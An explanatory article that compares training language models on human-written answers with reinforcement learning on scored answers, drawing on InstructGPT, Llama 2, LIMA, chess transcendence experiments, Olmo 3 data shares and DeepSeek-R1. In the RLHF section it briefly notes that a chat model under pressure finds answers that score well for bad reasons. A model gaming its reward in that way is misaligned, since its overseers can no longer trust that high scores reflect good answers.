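# The limits of training language models on human-written answers

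## How language models learn from human-written answers

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers train it further to turn it into a chat assistant. The simplest way is to collect good answers to sample questions and train the model to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A demonstration is a question or instruction paired with an answer for the model to imitate. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the answer, which at first was nearly always a person.

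Critics of training on human-written answers make three claims. The first is that a model trained to imitate people can't become better than the people it imitates. The second is that people are more reliable when they compare two answers than when they write one, so asking them to write wastes their judgement. The third is that imitating an answer that contains facts the model never learned trains it to fabricate, meaning to make confident false statements, including invented references, about things it doesn't know. Whether any of these claims holds depends on what the training adjusts and towards what.

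### Continuing a text and answering a question

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a typical arrangement in *LLAMA 2*. Meta's Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the software that cuts up the text splits every number into single digits. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase of training, the model receives the beginning of a text and outputs the probability that each of the 32,000 tokens comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Meta repeated this over 2 trillion tokens.

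Pretraining produces a base model, which is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) explains that this is because an answer is only one of the things that can follow a question in ordinary text. More questions may follow, as on an exam sheet, or a remark that the question is important. A skilled user can word a prompt so that the answer they want is the most likely continuation, but most people just want to ask their question.

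*It's All Training* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can teach small models the form of an answer without teaching them much else. It tested two base models with 600 million parameters, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. Neither gave any valid answers to multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 quiz questions, both gave answers that could be scored, but they got only 24.0 and 25.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. That is about what random guessing would get.

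SFT needs much less text than pretraining. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) puts the SFT run of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at about 1.3 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly three thousand times as many.

### What the training minimises

SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and applies it to the answers. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the demonstrated answer. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

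L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that token after the prompt and the preceding tokens of the demonstration.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer is "Canberra.", counted as three tokens: the word, the full stop and an invisible marker that ends the answer. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss in natural logarithms is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 ≈ 2.53. This equals minus the logarithm of 0.08, the probability of the whole answer. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.84.

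Suppose a careless demonstrator writes "Sydney." instead, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, with the other two tokens as before. The loss is 1.61, lower than it was for the correct answer, and training on this demonstration makes "Sydney" even more likely. This happens because the formula uses only the demonstrator's text and the model's probabilities, and doesn't measure whether the text is true or good.

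Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from demonstrations, call this simplest version behaviour cloning. The learner sees what the expert did in each situation and raises the probability of doing the same. At each position, the strength of the push towards the demonstrated token is one minus that token's current probability, so it is 0.8 for "Canberra" in the example and 0.2 for the end marker. Training therefore pushes hardest where the demonstration differs most from what the model would have written, and human writing differs the most. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares the perplexity of human-written answers with that of answers from several models. Perplexity is the average loss per token converted into a number of equally likely options. The human answers had the highest perplexity, with a median of 7.04 for the smaller of two Llama models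 and 5.44 for the larger.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence that a lower loss does not always mean better answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, they fine-tuned a model with sixteen passes over the same demonstrations. The loss on demonstrations held back from training began to worsen after the first pass, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving with further passes.

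### Learning from comparisons

Instead of writing an answer, a person can read two and say which is better. One such judgement is a comparison, and a ranking of several answers is a bundle of comparisons. To train on them, developers usually build a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these scores with the judgements:

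P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 75 percent. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, here three to one. The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 0.29 if the person picked A and 1.39 if the person picked B. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions.

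In reinforcement learning (RL) the chat model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. When the scores come from human comparisons, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is only an approximation of the people behind it, and a chat model under enough pressure finds answers that score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

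score − β · log(p_RL(answer) / p_SFT(answer))

Here p_RL is the answer's probability under the model being trained, and p_SFT is its probability under the model right after SFT. If β is 0.1, for example, an answer that has become twenty times more probable since SFT loses 0.3 points.

### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI had earlier used this combination for narrower tasks such as summarising. InstructGPT applied it to whatever customers typed in, and the sequence became standard. OpenAI used a screening test to select and hire about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3, its base model at the time, on these examples. At first the contractors also had to write prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that didn't follow them.

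The reward model used a further 33,000 prompts, for which the contractors ranked four to nine model answers at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since nine answers yield 36 of them. However, the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons. The RL step then used 31,000 prompts without human answers.

In blind comparisons, contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that gain, since a model trained only on demonstrations already beat GPT-3 with a carefully worded prompt. Adding reinforcement learning improved the results further. A year later, Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 in the same order, but argued that annotators'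 time was better spent comparing answers than writing them.

### Three variables that debates run together

Three things changed at once between InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) step and its reinforcement learning (RL) step: who wrote the answers, what signal the model received about them, and whether the answers came from a demonstrator or from the model in training. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't show on its own that learning from scores works better than imitation.

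Some terms in this debate are ambiguous. Goldberg, for instance, uses "RL" for every method in which the model writes an answer and an external scorer grades it, so the term combines the source of the answers with the training signal. "Synthetic data" can include answers from another company's model. Those answers are machine-written, but like a contractor's, they did not come from the model being trained. Training is on-policy only when the model being trained has just produced the answers itself.

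*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tests FLAME, a method that replaces human-written answers to factual questions with the base model's own and then trains the model to copy them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can instead use pairs of answers that the model did not write. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

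| Training stage | Who wrote the answers | Signal | Whose answers they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SFT | People | Text to copy | The demonstrator's |
| InstructGPT, RL | A model | Score | The model's own |
| FLAME, factual questions | A model | Text to copy | The base model's own, collected beforehand |
| Olmo 3 Think, SFT | Other models | Text to copy | The demonstrators' |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | Other models | Comparison | Two outside models' |

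The last two rows nearly isolate the effect of the training signal. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that after a first round of SFT, further SFT on reasoning texts written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, made their own model worse. They then paired answers from Qwen3 32B with worse ones from a Qwen3 model about a fiftieth of its size and trained on the pairs with DPO. The 32-billion-parameter version of their model improved from 66.2 to 70.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on a test of following precise instructions. The gains came from the contrast between the better and worse answers. No person wrote any of those answers, and none was on-policy.

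### How much people still write

Most developers of chat models do not publish their SFT data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, item by item, and its two latest recipes allow a rough count.

*Tulu 3* (2024) lists 939,344 SFT prompts. Only 1.8 percent come from collections of answers that people wrote for chat models, with 7,132 prompts from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, and 9,500 from No Robots, written by paid experts. A generous count that also includes Aya (a multilingual collection), FLAN (older language-processing tasks) and SciRIFF (scientific tasks) raises the share to about 23 percent. This is best read as an upper estimate, because the list doesn't record who wrote each answer, and reference answers in FLAN-style tasks are often just a label or a phrase.

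A year later, the list for Olmo 3 Instruct has 2,152,112 prompts. OpenAssistant supplies 7,132 of them, or 0.3 percent, and No Robots is no longer included. By the generous count, the human-written share is about 9 percent. It fell almost entirely because the rest of the list grew, for example with 227,579 tool-use examples that other models generated. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, has about 2.27 million examples. Some of the prompts come from OpenAssistant and Aya, but the developers discarded the human answers and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new ones. Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT, so across both stages the human-written share is below 5 percent even by the generous count.

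Counting examples probably overstates the human contribution. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, the models' answers were on average three times as long as the human ones. The *Tulu 3* developers chose to weight every token equally, so a long answer has more weight in training than a short one.

These figures come from a single laboratory, but the less detailed reports are consistent with them. *Grove MoE* (2025) describes a seed set of one to two million items, a mix of human annotations and open-source material, which its developers then "substantially expanded" with model-written answers because human ones were scarce and expensive. *FineInstructions* (2026) automatically turns ordinary web documents into billions of question-and-answer pairs, which are hard to classify as human or synthetic because people wrote the documents. Human demonstrations are now used mainly in small experiments,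 such as one in which Becker and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,468 of them from OpenAssistant.

Preference comparisons have also shifted from humans to machines, because machine-made ones cost less. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data at equal dollar budgets. Machine-made data produced high win rates for $200 to $400. Human data needed a budget about a hundred times larger to match it on general helpfulness, and didn't match it on summarising at any budget they tested.

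Imitation is still a large part of training, but models now write some of the answers being imitated. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote some of the answers used to train Olmo 3 Instruct. People may have written some of the answers GPT-4.1 was itself trained on, but OpenAI has not published how many. Using a model's answers also doesn't resolve the worry about facts. Goldberg pointed out in 2023 that a base model trained to copy GPT's answers has different knowledge from GPT, so it has the same problem as one that copies a person.

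## Does the writers' skill set an upper limit on the model?

In the discussion section of the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues argue that the writers' skill limits the model. Even good annotators write unevenly, they say, and a model trained on their answers learns to reproduce the poor ones along with the good ones. They add that the model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". In their view, reinforcement learning avoids this limit because the model can try answers that no annotator would have written, and people can still tell which of two answers is better, much as someone who can't paint can judge a painting. They also believe that people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them.

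Meta's experience with collecting demonstrations fits this argument but doesn't establish it. The quality of the writing clearly mattered. The team got a noticeably better model when it set aside millions of examples from public collections and used several thousand better ones of its own, and answers bought from different vendors produced markedly different models. The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations but went on to collect more than 1.4 million comparisons, partly because it checked 180 examples by hand and was surprised that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones.

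If the model already wrote about as well as the annotators, it had little left to learn from more answers of the same quality, which is a good reason to stop paying for them. However, this doesn't show where the limit is. A model that writes as well as the typical annotator may or may not be able to write better than the best one, and a result of "often competitive" on 180 examples isn't enough to determine which.

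### The two studies cited for models that surpass annotators

Touvron and colleagues hypothesize ("We posit") that RLHF is the reason language models now surpass human annotators in some tasks. They cite two papers from 2023 in support, only one of which is about writing.

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT sort 6,183 tweets and news articles into categories, such as whether a tweet was about content moderation or which side it took on a US internet law. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than workers who did the same task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The task involved no writing. The study also couldn't have detected a model that was better than the best people in it, three political science students trained by the researchers, because accuracy meant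 agreeing with those students, and any label they agreed on counted as correct.

The other paper does involve writing, though only a sentence at a time. In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) asked ChatGPT to explain why certain tweets were implicitly hateful, then compared its explanations of 100 tweets with human ones from an existing dataset. Crowd workers rated ChatGPT's explanations clearer, averaging 5.39 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale, but there was no significant difference in how informative they were. The human texts were brief notes on what a tweet implied, and the one the paper prints is four words long. Part of the gap in clarity may therefore come from comparing full sentences with notes.

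Neither team tested a version of ChatGPT without RLHF, so they couldn't tell whether its performance came from RLHF, the demonstrations or pretraining. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the people in these studies also weren't the ones whose answers ChatGPT had learned from. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can outdo its own demonstrators.

### Three different ceilings

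An upper limit set by the writers' skill could mean at least three things. The lowest limit is the average writer's skill, which a model trained on the group's answers would roughly match. A higher one is the best writer's skill, which the model could equal but never exceed. The highest is the best answer that any of the writers could have produced, perhaps on a good day or with a week to work on it. A model could do better on average than every individual writer and still never give an answer that none of them could have produced.

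Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes similar distinctions. He calls an AI "superhuman" in a weak sense if its error is no larger than the average person's, in a strong sense if its error is no larger than the best person's, and in a "super-strong" sense if it matches whichever person does best on each question. The difference between the strong and super-strong senses matters a lot in practice. An assistant that is both a decent lawyer and a decent doctor can easily be superhuman in the strong sense, because few people are both, even if it knows nothing that would surprise a lawyer or a doctor.

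The Llama 2 paper describes a cap on the model's performance, which is the best-writer ceiling. It also mentions answers that even the best annotators might not write, but that remark concerns the highest ceiling. Evidence that a model has exceeded one ceiling doesn't show that it has exceeded the other.

### What a perfect imitator would produce

Suppose that k writers each answer an equal share of the prompts, and that writer i gives answer y to prompt x with probability fᵢ(y | x). The SFT loss is smallest when the model gives each answer exactly the probability with which it turns up in the training data. This is the average over the writers:

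p(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

Let r(x, y) be the quality of an answer. The model's expected quality is the sum of p(y | x) · r(x, y) over all answers. Substituting the formula for p gives the average of the writers' expected qualities. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the model can't beat the best writer on average. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this for an ideal learner with unlimited data.

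Imitation does worse than Touvron and colleagues suggest, because a perfect imitator only matches the writers' average score, which is normally well below the best writer's. Suppose ten writers each write a tenth of the answers. Two always score 9 out of 10, six always score 7 and two always score 3. A perfect imitator produces 9-, 7- and 3-point answers in the same proportions, so it averages 6.6.

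The same imitator does much better if it writes four answers and someone picks the best. The chance that none of the four scores 9 is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the best answer scores 9 about 59 percent of the time. All four score 3 in only 0.16 percent of cases, and the best scores 7 in the remaining 41 percent. The average is

0.5904 × 9 + 0.4080 × 7 + 0.0016 × 3 ≈ 8.2

With sixteen answers it rises to about 8.9. It never goes above 9, because the imitator produces no answer better than that. The calculation also assumes a judge who always recognises the best answer.

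This example assumes that each writer is perfectly consistent, but real writers vary. Suppose instead that the two best writers score 8 half the time and 10 half the time. Their average is still 9, but one in ten of the imitator's answers scores 10, and the best of thirty answers scores about 9.9 on average. Selection raises the model's score above the best writers' average, using only answers that those writers sometimes give. Training on scored answers builds this selection into the model itself.

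### When the writers' errors cancel out

The proof that an imitator can't beat the best writer assumes that it draws its answers with the probabilities it has learned. Chat models usually don't work that way. Their developers can set a temperature, written τ, which changes each learned probability before the model picks:

new probability of y = p(y)^(1/τ) / (the same power summed over all the options)

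At τ = 1, the model's probabilities stay the same. Lowering τ below 1 makes likely options more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and in the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always gives the most probable answer.

Suppose each writer answers a factual question correctly 70 percent of the time, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over three alternatives. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.1. At a temperature of τ = 1, it is right as often as the writers. At τ = 0.5 it is right 94 percent of the time, and at τ = 0.25 more than 99 percent. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the writers. If 25 people are each right 70 percent of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can get the most votes without getting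 a majority.

Choosing the most probable answer improves on the writers only if they make different mistakes. If every writer knows the answers to the same 70 percent of the questions and shares the same misconception about each of the others, the most probable answer is wrong 30 percent of the time, just as each writer is. Choosing it can even reduce accuracy. If 40 percent of writers know the right answer to a question and 45 percent believe the same myth, an imitator at τ = 1 is right 40 percent of the time, but at a temperature near zero it almost always repeats the myth.

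Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained three language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free chess server, written out as plain lists of moves. They gave the models no board, no rules and no score for good moves. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, with one model for each limit. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty settings.

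At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a 1500-rated player should take more than 90 percent of the points against a 1000-rated opponent. At ordinary temperatures the advantage disappeared, as expected from the proof. So a model trained only by imitation can perform far better than the best person it learned from.

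The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play sensible moves and lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player. The model had learned the blunders too, but it stopped playing them at a low temperature.

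The model trained on players up to 1500 never got past them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is rather like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. They don't think a 1500-rated player resembles a 2000-rated player in this way, because the 1500-rated player's errors come from not understanding something that others at that level don't understand either. In support, they found that players' moves in the same position varied less as the rating limit rose, though they could only measure this in common positions, mainly openings and some endgames. Another possible explanation is that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. The two models trained on weaker players ended up at about the same level, which would fit this explanation too.

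Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find, so their work leaves open whether the skill of the best experts is an upper limit.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to written answers. Each chess position allows a limited number of moves, and the models learned from roughly a billion games. A typical set of demonstrations has one answer by one person for each prompt, so any vote has to take place across prompts that the model treats as similar. This could work for short factual answers, but no two writers produce the same letter or essay, and picking the likeliest word at each step isn't the same as finding the answer that most writers would agree on. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models on a reading comprehension test, but they had no measure of how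 well the people who wrote the models' training text would have done.

### When the writers know different things

A model can also outperform all of its writers by learning from each one the subject that writer knows best. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and describes it as a further mechanism besides the cancelling of errors.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 50 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each gets 70 percent. If the two of them answer training questions at random, a perfect imitator also gets 70 percent. If the lawyer writes nine tenths of the legal answers and the doctor nine tenths of the medical ones, the imitator gets 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 percent in both fields. It beats both writers without any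 change of temperature. The proof above no longer applies, because it assumed that every writer was equally likely to answer every prompt. For two writers a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the imitator can only beat both if the average over the test questions of

(quality of a − quality of b) × (share written by a − share written by b)

is greater than zero. In words, people have to write more about the things they are better at.

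Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts whose skill they knew exactly. They made up a network of facts about fictional entities, and each expert was right about a fixed share of the facts and wrong about the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small model, on paragraphs that the experts "wrote". When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. In the test of skill selection, each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts, the model came close to a perfect score, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to what they knew.

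Whether real demonstrators meet this condition depends on how a company uses them. People who write on the internet mostly choose their own subjects. But if contractors answer whichever prompt comes next, one who knows no tax law is as likely to write about it as one who used to practise it. Cunningham makes the related point that fine-tuning shifts the model from predicting what people who know about a topic would write to predicting what a particular group of non-expert paid workers would write. He thinks the model could lose some specialist knowledge as a result.

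Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could have answered. Each question joined two facts from different experts, as "What is the capital of the country where this author was born?" joins a birthplace and a capital. A Llama model with one billion parameters got 34 percent of these right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised this to 37 percent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60 percent. The model thus went beyond any single expert, although a person with both experts' notes would have found the questions easy.

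Cunningham suggests how an imitator could surpass the people it imitates. A model trained on old records of the night sky might pick up a cycle that none of the observers had noticed. It would repeat the astronomers' theory if asked what they believe, but it would give the right position if asked to continue the list of observations. In 2023 he knew of no clear real case. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It* also holds that an imitator could surpass the people it learned from.

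The page *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, drafted in early 2025, argues that learning to predict people is enough in principle to surpass them, and a later note on the page cites AI systems that have begun to do new mathematics. Most of those systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what imitation can do by itself.

### Abilities that the model already had

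A base model has trained on trillions of tokens before it sees its first demonstration, and much of that text is by people who know more than the contractors who write the demonstrations. The demonstrations may do little more than get the model to use what it has already learned. If so, the contractors' skill does not set an upper limit on the model.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this view its usual name, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use when responding to users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from question-and-answer sites and other online communities, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from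 an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 percent. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another collection. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating half of them excellent and finding that six failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, the results were only slightly worse.

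A thousand examples can't have taught the model much about the world, so most of what it knew must have come from pretraining. But the quality of the demonstrations seems to matter too. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, that had passed their filters for quality and style. It scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than the same model trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers from those sites. Some of the difference may be due to style, since the filters also did things like remove answers written in the first person.

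The larger problem is the measure, because crowd workers' preferences depend on both how an answer reads and whether it is right. A study from the same month showed how large the gap between the two can be.

### Copying a more capable writer

If the writers' skill limited a model, training it on answers from better writers should improve it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tried this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), with ChatGPT as the writer. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other published ChatGPT answers.

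The imitators learned to write like ChatGPT, in confident and well-organised paragraphs. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, they did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes worse. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers still rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, often because they missed the errors. One answer about a machine learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong. Adding more ChatGPT answers didn't improve the imitators' test results, but starting from a larger base model did.

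This casts doubt on LIMA's evidence, which also came largely from raters' preferences, but it supports part of LIMA's conclusion. Although the demonstrator was far more capable, the imitator stayed at the level of its base model because it was limited by its pretraining.

One result fits less well. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of one of the tests. A model trained on them improved a great deal on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The comparison can't show whether the model learned facts or learned to give short answers in the form the test expected.

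Gudibande and colleagues also left open whether a much larger and more varied set of answers would close the gap. Developers have since trained on much larger and more varied sets. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Think, for example, is many times larger than their collection of shared chats. Their result is about small amounts of broad imitation in 2023 and does not establish a general limit on what imitation can teach.

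### How much the later training adds

More recent work has tried to measure how much of a chat model's ability was there before fine-tuning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples each. One version learned from the LIMA set, and the others learned from worked examples of the task they would be tested on, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The task-specific models did far better, so training on general assistant answers doesn't bring out everything a base model can do. Supporters of the elicitation view could reply that 1,000 problems are too few to teach mathematics from scratch, and that these models too were mostly learning to use abilities they already had.

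*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) starts from a finished chat model instead. It isolates the changes that only shallowly adjust the choice of the next token and adds just those to the base model. This was enough to make the model's answers safe and free of toxic language, but it still trailed the chat model on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Style and refusals therefore seem to depend mainly on shallow changes, while part of the improvement in reasoning and accuracy depends on deeper ones.

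The lack of a definition of "superficial" is a problem for both studies. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes one. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and restates the hypothesis as the claim that having a pretrained model makes that program much shorter. In experiments with three models on mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong results from a pretrained model. For comparison, LIMA's 750,000 tokens come to roughly three megabytes of text.

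The same work found that good performance after pretraining often needed a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, and that post-training cut this to less than a kilobyte. These two findings are somewhat in tension, probably because a few kilobytes are enough for a good score on some tasks, while higher scores or harder tasks take much more. In that case post-training contributes a good deal, even if it mostly makes existing abilities easy to reach.

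The small programs matter most for the ceiling argument. A few kilobytes is a page or two of text, far too little to hold what a skilled writer knows about law or medicine. When a program that small is enough, the ability came from pretraining, so the demonstrators' skill can't be its upper limit. Weak demonstrators can still make the model worse, because SFT keeps adjusting the model towards whatever text it receives rather than finding the shortest program that works. A base model that could have given an excellent answer will learn to give a mediocre one if it is trained to match thousands of mediocre answers.

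## What changes when the model's own answers are scored

Most published comparisons between imitating human answers and training on a model's own scored answers change at least two of three things: whether a person or a model wrote the answers, whether the answers came from the model being trained, and the training signal. The clearest results come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so the score doesn't depend on a reader's taste.

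### Human solutions against the model's own

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, compared training on human-written answers with training on the model's own, using Google's PaLM 2. They took 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS collection. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. A program threw out every solution with a wrong final answer and all code that failed its tests. The researchers kept at most ten solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and fine-tuned the base model on them. The improved model then wrote a new batch of solutions, and the researchers repeated the process, fine-tuning from the base model again.

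This method uses the score only to filter answers. Each answer's ordinary SFT loss is multiplied by its score r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model imitates its own correct answers and learns nothing from the wrong ones.

Training on these solutions worked substantially better than training on the human-written ones supplied with the problems, especially for the larger model. Singh and colleagues point out that this comparison wasn't quite fair, because there was usually one human solution per problem but up to ten from the model. They therefore ran a stricter test on about 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once. They trained one copy of the model on a single human solution per question, and another on one of the model's own correct solutions per question, picked at random. The copy trained on the model's solutions still did better.

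The two copies in this test differed in who wrote the solutions they were trained on. Both learned by SFT, and both sets of solutions reached the right answer, so neither the training signal nor correctness explains the result. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model learns better from its own solutions because they are closer to what it would write anyway. With human solutions, much of the training may go into matching the writer's phrasing rather than learning the mathematics.

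A smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger one's solutions than from human ones, even with only one solution per question and fewer questions. With several of the larger model's solutions per question, it did better than with its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. The model-written solutions therefore worked better than human ones at least partly because a similar model wrote them.

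Repeating the cycle helped only up to a point. On MATH, the larger model scored 41.0 percent after the second round and 41.9 percent after the third, compared with 40.3 percent after a single round with three times as many solutions. On the programming problems, the second round lowered the test results, apparently because the model had begun to overfit a small set of problems. The method still needed people to supply the problems, the reference answers and the tests.

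### A model trained without reasoning demonstrations

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further and left out the imitation step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The paper gives three reasons for avoiding human examples of reasoning: they are expensive to collect in large numbers, they pass on people's biases, and they leave a model's performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". Touvron and colleagues made the same claim about writing.

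According to an appendix, human solutions also often leave out the steps where the writer checks the work or reconsiders. Even an expert's polished proof rarely includes the wrong turns that preceded it, so a model that learns from such proofs gets no practice at noticing and correcting a mistake.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A set of rules gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Training then compared each answer's reward r with those of the other 15:

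advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format but only four are correct, so r is 1 for those four and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and, unlike the filter in *Beyond Human Data*, also makes the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method only works on problems that the model already solves sometimes.

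Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without seeing demonstrations of this during fine-tuning. It may have seen some in pretraining, because the base model's training text included a great deal of mathematics and, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. To check whether this explained the gains, DeepSeek ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first commercial reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on the same competition, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary chat version.

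The paper's summary presents R1-Zero's success as an improvement over training on human demonstrations, but no experiment tested that cleanly. The nearest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base. V3 scored 39.2 percent on AIME, about half of R1-Zero's result. But V3 was trained with both SFT and RL, so the two models differ in far more than whether they were trained on human demonstrations.

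### Why DeepSeek put demonstrations back

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument, and the model wrote poorly outside mathematics and programming. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, whose training began with a few thousand demonstrations based on R1-Zero's reasoning. DeepSeek kept solutions that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and people then checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* says the motive was mainly to make the product pleasant to use.

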